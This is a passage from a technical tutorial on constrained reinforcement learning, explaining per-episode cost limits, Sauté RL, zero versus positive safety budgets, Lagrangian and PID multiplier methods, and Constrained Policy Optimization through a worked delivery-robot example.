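Wachi and colleagues also list a "state constraint", which limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Despite its name, it constrains an average, so an agent may enter those states as long as it does so rarely enough.

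### A limit on every episode

P(C ≤ d) = 1

This constraint must hold with certainty on every trip, or "almost surely" in the mathematical literature, but a large budget can still allow many collisions. With a budget of 0.05 and a cost of 1 per collision, a single collision exceeds the budget, so the robot always takes the long route. With a budget of 1, each trip may include one collision, so the robot always takes the short route and has 200,000 collisions in a million trips.

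The zero-cost constraint is the case d = 0. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) write it as a constraint that requires the probability of a positive cost at any step to be zero. Since costs are never negative, a policy meets it exactly when its expected cost is 0, so in principle any algorithm for expected-cost constraints can aim for it.

The table applies each constraint to the two-route example.

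| Constraint | Trips on the short route | Average reward | Collisions in a million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.05 | 25% | 7 | 50,000 |
| Probability of a collision at most 0.05 | 25% | 7 | 50,000 |
| Value at risk (α = 0.9) at most 0.05 | 50% | 8 | 100,000 |
| Mean of the worst 10% at most 0.05 | 2.5% | 6.1 | 5,000 |
| Q_c at most 0.05 at every state | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| Every trip at most 0.05 | 0% | 6 | 0 |
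| Every trip at most 1 | 100% | 10 | 200,000 |

Limits on the variance of the return, which Wachi and colleagues mention as useful in finance, would not help here. The short route gives a reward of 10 on every trip, even when there is a collision, so the return from always taking it has a variance of 0.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Suppose the robot makes 20 trips per shift and may bump the kerb at most three times per shift, with certainty. Like the flag for a knocked parcel, the number of bumps left has to be part of the state. Adding this remaining budget, z, is called state augmentation. The value of z starts at d and changes after every step:

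zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Without discounting, each bump lowers z by 1, so three bumps take it from 3 to 0. The robot can learn to cut corners while z is positive and go round them when it reaches 0. With discounting, dividing by γ adjusts for the lower weight of later costs. If γ is 0.9, a bump on the first step leaves 2/0.9, or about 2.2, because a bump on the next step counts for only 0.9. Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there. The episode therefore stays within budget exactly when z is never negative.

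Sootla and colleagues use this to remove the constraint from the problem. Their method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), gives the agent its normal reward while z is zero or more and a fixed penalty n on every step once z falls below zero. Only the simulator changes, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. They prove that if n is infinite and some policy avoids the penalty with certainty, the best policy for the new problem is also the best policy that stays within the limit on every episode.

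A computer needs a finite n, so the proof holds only approximately. As with a fixed penalty in the reward, the robot keeps taking the short route if n is too small. If a trip that exceeds the budget earns −n in place of its reward, the short route is worth 8 − 0.2n on average, so the robot always takes it when n is below 10. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares several such rules for AI agents with a spending limit. One gives zero reward to any run that overspends. Under that rule the short route is worth 8 on average, so the robot would always take it and collide on 20% of trips.

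A very large n can also increase violations. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found fewer violations as n rose from 0 to 100, but more at 10,000 and 100,000. They attributed the increase to numerical problems in training.

The Sauté experiments compared the method with Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization, training each agent five times and testing on 100 episodes. In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, the Sauté agents stayed within the budget in every episode, while each of the other methods exceeded it in some. A hundred episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%, so this result does not establish the intended guarantee of staying within the budget with probability one. In a harder Safety Gym task, the Sauté agents exceeded the budget in a few episodes. The other methods exceeded it regularly but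 performed better at the task on average.

When the double pendulum agent was trained with the penalty but without z in its state, it left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Including z also lets one policy work with different budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few violations. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 gave even better results.

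Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prevent violations during training, that each further constraint adds a dimension to the state, and that a limit on every episode can be too restrictive. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses the last problem with a "soft" update of the remaining budget in random environments, which keeps the total cost within the limit on average instead of in every episode.

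### Should a safety budget be above zero?

Most work on safe reinforcement learning allows some cost. Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, commonly uses a limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues argue that the limit should be zero when any cost means a catastrophe, because no such failure is acceptable. They say that setting a positive limit confuses the problem specification with a tuning parameter of the algorithm. The specification should state what people will tolerate, whereas researchers adjust a tuning parameter until training works and may need a different value for each task.

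Researchers end up setting budgets above zero for a practical reason. Zhang and colleagues, who also want policies with no cost, report that when the episode budget is close to 0, the agent often either stops improving or exceeds the budget. An episode may have thousands of steps, and it is hard for the algorithm to identify which of them caused the violation. A looser budget makes learning easier, but a budget chosen for that reason is based on what the algorithm can learn, not on a judgement about harm.

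Wagner and colleagues accept positive budgets for what they call soft constraints, such as battery use or wear and tear. Zhang and colleagues recommend episode budgets for energy and resources, and per-step limits for accidents. The clearest case for a positive budget is money, where a budget of zero would make no sense. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) describes AI agents that choose between cheaper and more expensive models at each step and may not spend more than a fixed amount, such as $0.50, on any task.

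A zero-cost constraint is harder to use when some risk is unavoidable. If the long route also had a 0.1% chance of a collision, no policy would satisfy the constraint, short of leaving the robot in the depot. Wagner and colleagues say that their method, at least in the idealised version they analyse, still converges to the lowest achievable cost when that cost is positive. But this gives safety absolute priority over reward. If another route had a 0.11% chance of a collision and a reward of 10, the robot would still take the long route, giving up 4 million points over a million trips to avoid about 100 collisions. That may be right if the collisions cause serious injuries, but it is probably wrong if they only scrape bumpers.

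The objection to a limit of 25 is convincing because nobody has justified letting a robot hit 25 things, but it doesn't apply to every positive limit. Sootla and colleagues say that a 99% chance of landing a plane safely may not be enough. That is surely true, but a limit of one crash in many millions of landings is also above zero. A designer who takes such a number from a safety standard, and does not loosen it when training goes badly, is treating it as a specification rather than a tuning parameter.

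### Raising the limit from 0 to 15

Wagner and colleagues tested the effect of a positive limit by training four existing methods on four Safety Gymnasium tasks with cost limits of 0 and 15. Two of the methods are Lagrangian (TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO), and two limit the size of each policy update (CPO and C-TRPO). The researchers recorded the share of episodes with no violation and the "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as 0. The table shows two of the tasks. In Car Circle, a car earns reward for circling quickly without leaving a marked area, and in Point Goal, a simple robot moves to a goal among hazards.

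| Method | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (81%) | 6.8 (44%) | 0.09 (79%) | −0.18 (82%) |
| RCPO | 10 (90%) | 9.4 (61%) | −0.01 (85%) | 1.0 (71%) |
| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | 8.3 (54%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.29 (69%) |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 (97%) | 11 (69%) | −2.2 (88%) | 1.2 (66%) |

*Each cell gives the safe reward, with the share of episodes without a violation in brackets.*

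Safety fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons between limits. The exception, TRPO-Lagrangian in Point Goal, is within the variation between training runs. Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the methods became much less safe without substantially improving their rewards. In Car Circle, that is true of the two Lagrangian methods but not of CPO and C-TRPO, which had hardly learned the task with a limit of 0. Their safe reward rose from less than 1 to 8.3 and 11, even though many of their episodes counted as zero because of violations.

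The same scoring rule makes the results hard to interpret for Swimmer Velocity, where a simulated swimmer must stay below a speed limit. With a cost limit of 15, at most 1% of episodes were free of violations, so the safe reward had to be close to 0 however well the swimmer moved. A policy that breaks the speed limit a few times in each episode can keep its average cost within 15, so the methods may have done what the cost limit allowed.

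The experiment suggests that a limit of 15 increases both reward and violations, and that the reward gained per added violation depends heavily on the task and the method. The researchers tried only one positive limit, so the experiment does not show that all positive limits are bad. In Car Circle, their proposed algorithm, SB-TRPO, had a safe reward of 7.5 with 99% of episodes free of violations. This is good evidence that neither a limit of 15 nor the poor rewards of CPO and C-TRPO at a limit of 0 were unavoidable in that task.

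### Choosing a positive number

Where some cost is tolerable, the designer can use the multiplier, which is the weight on the cost at the best feasible policy, to find how much reward the next unit of budget would add. In the two-route example the multiplier is 20, the penalty per collision at which the two routes are worth the same, so raising the budget by 0.01 adds 0.2 to the average reward.

The multiplier often changes with the budget. In one test in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), where an algorithm chooses between controllers, cutting the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the lowest achievable loss from 0.116 to 0.292 and the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. In another, where the budget limited average discomfort in kelvin-hours per day, cutting it from 30 to 2 raised the multiplier only from 0.10 to 0.34. A designer who compares a few budgets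 this way can see where further caution starts to raise the loss sharply, but still has to judge whether that caution is worth the higher loss.

The budget in the program should also be lower than the highest cost people will accept. Feng (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, traces many violations to algorithms that seek the highest possible reward in every update while estimating the cost from limited data. The best policy's expected cost usually equals the budget, so small errors can make the true cost exceed it. If the robot's true collision rate were 6%, a sample of 1,000 trips would still have a collision rate of 5% or less about one time in ten.

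## Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The linear program requires known transition probabilities. When they are unknown, the usual method subtracts the cost from the reward, weighted by a multiplier λ, and adjusts λ during training according to how far the policy is over or under its cost budget.

### Why a fixed penalty may fail

The designer could also use a fixed weight. In the two-route example, the robot then always takes the short route if the penalty is below 20 points per collision and never takes it if the penalty is above 20. At exactly 20, the routes tie.

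The designer also cannot work out the number 20 in advance, because it is the short route's 4 extra points divided by its 20% collision rate, which the robot discovers only by driving. If the rate were 10%, the tie would move to 40, and a robot trained with a penalty of 30 would take the short route every time and collide on 10% of trips. The budget of 0.05 would mean the same thing in both cases. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the right weights depend on the transition probabilities, which nobody knows beforehand. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) add in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the task itself.

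The right weight also changes during training. In the experiments in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), simulated robots that earned high rewards needed a larger penalty to respect the constraint than robots that earned little. Since a robot's reward also grows as it learns, a penalty that suits the trained robot is too large early in training. Suppose the delivery robot at first completes only a quarter of its deliveries, and earns 2.5 on the short route and 1.5 on the long one. The two routes then tie at a penalty of 5, so a penalty of 20 is four times too large. With such a large penalty, an agent may learn only to avoid costs and never learn to earn the reward.

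### The Lagrangian and its dual

The Lagrangian combines the reward, the cost and the budget in one expression, with λ at zero or more:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The method is attractive in practice because any standard algorithm can solve this problem.

A feasible policy has J_c ≤ d, so its L is at least as large as its J. The maximum of L over all policies, g(λ), is therefore an upper bound on the best reward a feasible policy can earn. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

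For the delivery robot, with p as the share of trips on the short route:

L = 6 + 4p − λ(0.2p − 0.05) = 6 + 0.05λ + (4 − 0.2λ)p

If λ is below 20, the coefficient of p is positive, so the best p is 1 and g(λ) = 10 − 0.15λ. If λ is above 20, the coefficient is negative, so the best p is 0 and g(λ) = 6 + 0.05λ.

| λ | Best share of trips on the short route | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 8.5 |
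| 20 | any | 7 |
| 30 | 0% | 7.5 |
| 40 | 0% | 8 |

The lowest limit is 7, at λ = 20. The best feasible policy also earns 7, so the two problems have the same value.

### Zero duality gap, and what it leaves open

The difference between the two values is the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that it is zero when the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). The delivery robot problem meets both conditions, and always taking the long route satisfies the second because its cost is 0 and the budget is 0.05.

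The proof uses the curve of best achievable reward against budget. For the robot, this curve rises as 6 + 20d up to a budget of 0.2 and then stays flat at 10. The gap is zero whenever the curve never bends upwards, and it never does because the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set. This means that for any two policies, other policies can achieve every combination of reward and cost on the straight line between theirs. Randomised policies are essential. If the robot could use only deterministic policies, its best reward would stay at 6 until the budget reached 0.2 and then jump to 10. The lowest limit from the dual would still be 7, so the gap would be 1.

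A neural network can't represent every policy, so in practice the gap is only approximately zero. If the network can match any policy to within ε in every state, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is a multiple of 100ε. They also concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they are not general approximators.

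The researchers tested the theory on a small grid in which an agent had to cross one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm solved the problem for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single small policy improvement step instead of the exact solution, the gap shrank more slowly. It grew when the policy was coarse and had to treat many neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest policy the agent did not learn to reach the goal.

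The theorem shows that two values are equal, but a designer needs a policy. At λ = 20 the value is right, but every policy of the delivery robot achieves it, including the one that always takes the short route. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used another example to show that this is a general obstacle. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two options at each place with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each.

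No fixed weights lead to this policy. Suppose a step at the base earns 1 and a step in a region earns that region's weight. If the weights differ, the agent ignores the region with the lower weight. If they are equal and below 1, the agent returns to the base every second step, so at least one region gets at most a quarter of its time. If they are equal and above 1, it never returns to the base. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

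The zero duality gap also depends on the transition probabilities being known and fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where they are uncertain and the policy must perform well in the worst case. The gap is positive in this example, but returns to zero when the uncertainty is removed. The theorem may therefore not apply to a robot that must stay within its budget on both dry and icy pavement.

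### When a large penalty is enough

There is a respectable case for a fixed penalty after all. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state that a penalty works if its weight is at least as large as the best multiplier. Their penalty applies to the excess over the budget, whereas the penalties above charge for every collision. With a weight w, the simplest version of this idea maximises

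J(π) − w · max(0, J_c(π) − d)

With w = 30, the delivery robot incurs no penalty for taking the short route on up to 25% of trips. Each percentage point beyond that adds 0.04 to the reward and 0.06 to the penalty, so the robot stops at 25%, which is the best feasible policy. Any w above 20 gives the same result, so the designer does not need to find an exact value.

Hazra and colleagues use a smoothed version that also gives the agent a small reward for staying under the budget, and their theorem looks too strong here. With w = 40 and the smoothing parameter at 1, this reward outweighs the benefit of the short route, so the robot never takes it. With the parameter at 0.01, the robot takes the short route on about 21.5% of trips, which is close to optimal.

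When the cost budget is zero, the excess over the budget is the cost itself, so an ordinary penalty per collision is enough. Any penalty above 20 makes the robot take the long route every time, as the constraint requires. By linear programming theory, some finite penalty is always large enough in a problem with finitely many states and actions. This seems to me the best argument against the multiplier, and it applies to the constraints that matter most for serious accidents.

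With continuous actions, there may be no finite penalty that enforces a cost limit of zero. Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, earns v, and collides with probability v². With a penalty of λ per collision, its best speed is 1/(2λ), which is above zero however large λ is. A penalty of 20 leaves one collision in 1,600 trips, and a penalty of 200 leaves one in 160,000. Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not apply.

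Choosing the size of the penalty remains a practical problem. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) say in *CSPO* that penalty methods produce overcautious policies or persistent violations unless they are carefully tuned. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, train a second network to set the penalty according to the size of the violation. Lagrangian methods automate roughly what a designer does when raising the penalty by hand until the violations stop.

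### The training loop

A Lagrangian method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the episode costs to get an estimate of J_c.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size. This raises λ if the policy is over budget and lowers it if the policy is under.
4. Update the policy to increase J − λJ_c.

The slope of g at λ is d − J_c, so step 3 moves λ in the direction that lowers g, towards the λ that gives the lowest bound. This is called dual descent, or dual ascent when the original problem is written as a minimization.

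The table shows training for the delivery robot with η = 40 and an initial λ of 1, assuming that step 4 finds the best policy for the current λ in every round and that the cost estimate is exact.

| Round | λ | Route | Expected collisions per trip | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | short | 0.2 | +6 |
| 2 | 7 | short | 0.2 | +6 |
| 3 | 13 | short | 0.2 | +6 |
| 4 | 19 | short | 0.2 | +6 |
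| 5 | 25 | long | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | 23 | long | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | 21 | long | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | 19 | short | 0.2 | +6 |

From round 4 on, the sequence 19, 25, 23, 21 repeats forever. In each cycle the robot takes the short route in one round out of four, so the average reward is 7 and the average cost is 0.05. But each policy in the cycle takes the short route either always or never, so no single policy takes it on 25% of trips.

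The average cost meets the budget in the long run because λ tracks the total excess. Each round changes λ by 40 times that round's excess over the budget, so the total excess is the total change in λ divided by 40. Since λ never goes above 25, the total excess never goes above 24/40, or 0.6, and after 100 rounds the average cost is at most 0.056. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if λ keeps updating in this way, the long-run average cost meets the budget with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible excess in one step. Counting each trip as a step, the robot's B is 0.95, which gives a bound of 18 points, too loose to guarantee anything. A smaller step size tightens the bound but makes the robot slower to leave the short route at the start.

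The final policy from training may violate the constraint. If training stops after round 8, for example, the final policy takes the short route every time and has four times the permitted number of collisions. The standard theoretical solution is a mixture policy, which keeps every policy from training and draws one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory, and that a policy drawn at random may badly violate the constraint. If the delivery company draws one policy per robot rather than one per trip, about a quarter of its robots will always take the short route. According to Lu and colleagues, practitioners therefore deploy the final policy and give up the guarantee.

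Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to make λ part of the state, train one policy that can act on any value of λ, and keep updating λ as in step 3 after deployment. If the delivery robot updates λ after each trip, a trip without a collision lowers λ by 2 and a collision raises it by 38. If λ starts at 19, the robot takes the short route until it hits something, on average on the fifth trip, and then takes the long route until about 20 trips have passed since the start. It has about one collision in 20 trips, as the budget allows.

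### Damping the oscillation

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy changes gradually between rounds, so the jumps in the table become gradual oscillations. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO) addresses this by learning at three speeds. A network that estimates future reward minus penalised cost learns fastest, the policy learns more slowly, and the multiplier λ changes slowest. This keeps λ almost constant while the policy adapts, as the convergence proof requires. PPO-Lagrangian applies the same four steps to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps each policy update small by clipping the effect of large changes.

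Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that a slowly updated multiplier allows many rounds of violations before the penalty takes full effect. They found oscillating or overshooting costs in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried with the ordinary method. In control engineering terms, step 3 is an integral controller, because λ responds only to the accumulated excess. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is falling fast, and peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The cost then drops too far, and λ takes time to come down.

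The two-route example shows why nothing stops the waves. If p moves at a speed proportional to 4 − 0.2λ, and λ at a speed proportional to 0.2p − 0.05, the equations are those of a weight on a spring without friction. The pair swings around p = 0.25 and λ = 20 and never settles. Stooke and colleagues add the missing friction with two further terms:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, J_c − J_c,previous))

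Here I is the running total of the excess, which may not fall below zero. The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds immediately to the current excess and falls as soon as the cost falls. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds to a rise in cost before the policy reaches the budget. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method. With gradual updates and some damping, the delivery robot can settle at 25%, the randomised policy that the cycle in the table always skips.

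A large λ would make the policy updates very large, so Stooke and colleagues divide the update by 1 + λ. At λ = 20, the reward then has a weight of about 5% and the cost about 95%. They also train separate networks to estimate future reward and future cost, because a single network estimating r − λc would become outdated whenever λ changed.

In a simulated task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, a proportional term removed most of the oscillation at cost limits from 50 to 200. The derivative term also removed the initial overshoot and slowed the cost's rise near the limit. These results are average costs per episode, with limits far above zero, so they are evidence about the stability of training but provide little evidence about rare accidents.

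Belouadah and colleagues use a similar method that also accounts for how steeply the cost changes with the policy. They add a correction that acts only when the policy is over budget, and use this slope to set its size. The smallest step back to the budget is the excess divided by the slope. For a delivery robot that always takes the short route, the excess is 0.15 and the slope is 0.2, so a step of 0.75 brings the cost to exactly the 25% budget. Where the cost is steep, a large correction would overshoot. Their algorithm aims for only a fraction of the full step because estimates of the slope are noisy. They prove that the correction leaves the candidate solutions of the original problem unchanged, and they report faster returns to safety than other methods in navigation and walking tasks.

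### Getting one good final policy

Another line of work changes the problem so that the final policy converges, a property called last-iterate convergence. Most earlier methods do this by adding a small bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a similar smoothing term for the multiplier. The bonus is commonly entropy. For the delivery robot, an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 makes the best share of short trips fall smoothly as λ rises, instead of jumping at λ = 20. The share passes 25% at λ ≈ 25.5, so the multiplier can stop there. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) belongs to this group. Lu and colleagues criticise these methods as hard to implement or limited to simplified settings.

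They use an augmented Lagrangian instead, an old method from constrained optimisation that adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier term. A quadratic penalty alone, (β/2) times the square of the excess, always leaves some violation. For the robot the excess would be 20/β, so β = 1,000 gives a collision rate of 7% instead of 5%. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) accepts such a penalty without any multiplier for an agent that has to explore under a constraint. The augmented method uses the multiplier to remove the remaining violation:

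maximise J(π) − (β/2) · max(0, J_c(π) − d + λ/β)²

In each round, the algorithm solves this problem approximately and then raises λ by β/2 times the excess. With β = 1,000, the delivery robot's multiplier rises from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5, approaching 20. The robot's share of short trips falls from 35% to 30%, 27.5% and 26.25%, approaching 25%. The quadratic term breaks the tie at λ = 20, so the last policy is the best one and no mixture is necessary.

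However, each round is harder to solve because the effective penalty on a collision is now λ plus β times the current excess, so it changes whenever the policy does. A very large β also makes the problem hard to solve numerically. Lu and colleagues prove convergence for policies stored as tables and for a simple class of parametrised policies. The number of policy-gradient evaluations grows with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error can take 64 times as many. On a small grid task, their final policy approached the optimum smoothly while an ordinary Lagrangian method kept oscillating. With neural networks on larger simulated tasks, they report results comparable to PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization. Those results are respectable for a method with a convergence proof in simpler settings, but they aren't yet a reason for practitioners to switch.

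### Sensitivity to the multiplier's settings

A designer who uses a Lagrangian method chooses a step size η and a starting value for λ instead of a fixed λ. In the two-route example, the step size determines how many collisions the robot has before it first changes its behaviour. Suppose each round has 100 trips. With η = 40, the robot takes the short route for 4 rounds and has about 80 collisions. With η = 4, it takes the short route for 32 rounds and has about 640 collisions, while the budget allows 160 over those rounds.

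Stooke and colleagues varied the step size K_I over several orders of magnitude. In a task where a four-legged robot walks to goals, with a cost limit of 50, larger values made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but also lowered the reward. At K_I = 0.1 in the button task, the weight on the cost jumped between its extremes from one round to the next, and the robot had little chance to learn the task. Adding a proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of noise for K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. It also reduced the total excess cost during training in all four tasks, for most values of K_I. Each point was an average of four runs.

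The scale of the reward matters as much. If the delivery company counts its reward in units a tenth as large, the routes earn 100 and 60 and the best policy stays the same, but the right multiplier becomes 200. With η = 40, the robot then takes the short route for 34 rounds instead of 4. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost part of each update by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's. In their test on a simple navigation task, training was nearly identical when they scaled the reward by 0.1, 1 or 10, but differed greatly without the correction.

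Hazra and colleagues describe the Lagrangian, PID and augmented methods as very sensitive to their parameters, but they are arguing for their own method, which also has a penalty weight and a smoothing parameter to set. Sweeps by Stooke and colleagues suggest that the PID version is less sensitive than that, since it tolerates a wide range of step sizes. It does add two settings, which they tuned by hand.

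The settings matter more when the budget is zero, because J_c − d is then never negative and step 3 can never lower λ. This does no harm in the basic two-route example. The multiplier goes 1, 9, 17, 25, the robot switches to the long route, and λ stays at 25 because there are no more collisions. But if the long route has a 1% chance of collision, and the robot may also stay in the depot for a reward of 0 and no risk, λ keeps rising by 0.4 per round. After about 1,440 more rounds it passes 600, the long route's penalized reward becomes negative, and the robot stays in the depot. That is the only policy that satisfies the constraint, but a designer who wrote zero to mean "as safe as practical" would see the robot deliver for a long time and then stop.

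When the cost limit is 0, the multiplier λ also keeps the accumulated cost of every collision from early training, even after the robot's driving has changed. With a positive limit, a run of safe rounds would bring λ down again. A proportional term helps a little because it falls with the cost, but the running total still cannot fall. A multiplier stuck too high may partly explain the low rewards of the Lagrangian methods in Wagner and colleagues' Point Goal tests with a limit of 0, although the two methods without this update rule did even worse.

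Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, remove the multiplier. They object that ordinary penalties respond to costs the agent has already incurred and ignore those it is heading for. They multiply the reward at each step by a weight that depends on the cost so far plus a prediction of the cost to come. With a budget of 25 and their example settings, the weight is almost 1 for most of the range, about 0.67 at an expected total of 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. A negative weight turns a negative reward into a gain, so the scheme makes sense only for positive rewards. It also compares the expected total at every step with the whole budget, so it acts more like a limit at every state than a limit on the average. Like a limit at every state, it keeps the delivery robot on the long route.

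## Training with trust-region updates

Trust-region methods are designed to keep every policy within the cost budget during training, whereas a Lagrangian method corrects violations after they happen. They limit each update to a small region around the current policy, where data from that policy can still be used to estimate the cost of a changed one. Within that region, they choose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to meet the budget.

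*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for neural networks, and its method, CPO, is still the usual starting point. CPO extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier method that limits each update in the same way but has no cost constraint.

### How far the cost can change in one update

CPO predicts costs with the cost advantage of an action, A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s). V_c(s) is the expected future cost from state s under the current policy, so the advantage is the extra expected cost of choosing a now and then following the policy. If the delivery robot takes the short route on 10% of trips, V_c at the depot is 0.02. The short route then has an advantage of 0.18, and the long route has an advantage of −0.02.

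For any two policies π and π′, an exact identity gives the difference in cost:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The advantage here is computed for the old policy π but averaged over the states and actions of the new policy π′. Computing this average would require running every candidate policy first. CPO therefore averages over the states that π visited and uses π′ only for the action probabilities. The result is called the surrogate cost.

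The surrogate does not account for the change in how often the new policy visits each state. Suppose the short route's 20% collision risk comes from one blind corner. The robot drives fast there half the time, with a 40% chance of a collision, and slowly otherwise, with no chance of one. A proposed policy takes the short route on 20% of trips instead of 10% and drives fast at the corner 75% of the time. Its true cost is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.06. The surrogate predicts 0.05, which is the current 0.02, plus 0.02 for more short trips at the old mix of speeds, plus 0.01 for driving fast more often on the old number of short trips. It leaves out the effect of driving fast more often on the extra trips, so a policy predicted to meet the 0.05 budget exactly exceeds it by 20%.

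Achiam and colleagues bound this error:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) ≤ E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2γε · D_TV / (1 − γ)²

The average now uses the old policy's states. D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities, averaged over those states. When the robot goes from 10% to 25% short trips, D_TV is 0.15. The number ε is the new policy's largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state. The last term follows because the shares of time spent in each state change by at most 2γD_TV/(1 − γ) in total. Each shifted visit can change the cost by at most ε, and dividing by 1 − γ turns an average per step into a total.

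TRPO instead limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old action probabilities. Because the total variation distance satisfies D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), limiting the KL divergence also limits the error.

### The surrogate problem

Achiam and colleagues show that if an algorithm put the whole right-hand side of the bound into the constraint, every update would satisfy the budget as long as the first policy did. But the steps would be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the error term is about 14,000 times the square root of the KL divergence, so a policy one unit below its budget could move by a KL divergence of only about five billionths, unless the change also lowered the surrogate cost.

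CPO drops the error term and relies on a fixed trust region to keep the error small. At each update, it looks for a policy π that solves this problem:

- Maximise the expected reward advantage over π_k, the current policy.
- Keep J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d, so that the surrogate cost stays within the budget.
- Keep the average KL divergence between π and π_k at or below δ, the size of the trust region.

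Suppose the delivery robot starts with 10% short trips and δ is 0.01. The trust region allows an increase to about 14.5% in the first update and about 19.7% in the second. In the third, it would allow slightly more than 25%, but the budget limits the robot to 25%, the best feasible policy, and it stays there. The surrogate is exact in this example because every trip starts at the depot under any policy. With exact cost estimates, the robot therefore never exceeds its budget, and training ends with the randomised policy that the basic Lagrangian loop kept jumping over.

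### Solving the problem for a neural network

For a network with parameters θ, CPO replaces the reward and cost by straight-line approximations and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. The update Δ is the change in θ that solves

maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of the surrogate reward and cost, and c = J_c(π_k) − d is the current excess over the budget. H is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly changes in the parameters affect the action probabilities. When both limits bind, the solution is

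Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb) / μ

where λ is a multiplier on the cost and μ is one for the trust region. The network may have thousands of parameters, but with one cost CPO has to find only these two numbers, for which Achiam and colleagues give a formula. H is harder to handle. With 10,000 parameters it has 100 million entries, so CPO approximates the products H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which never inverts the matrix.

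CPO calculates λ from scratch for each batch of data. In the robot's first two updates λ is 0, because the budget does not bind, and in the third it is 20. A Lagrangian method's multiplier gets that high only after violations accumulate.

The approximations can still produce a policy that is over budget. Sometimes the next update can correct this, but the policy may be so far over that no policy in the trust region meets the budget. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores the reward:

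Δ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

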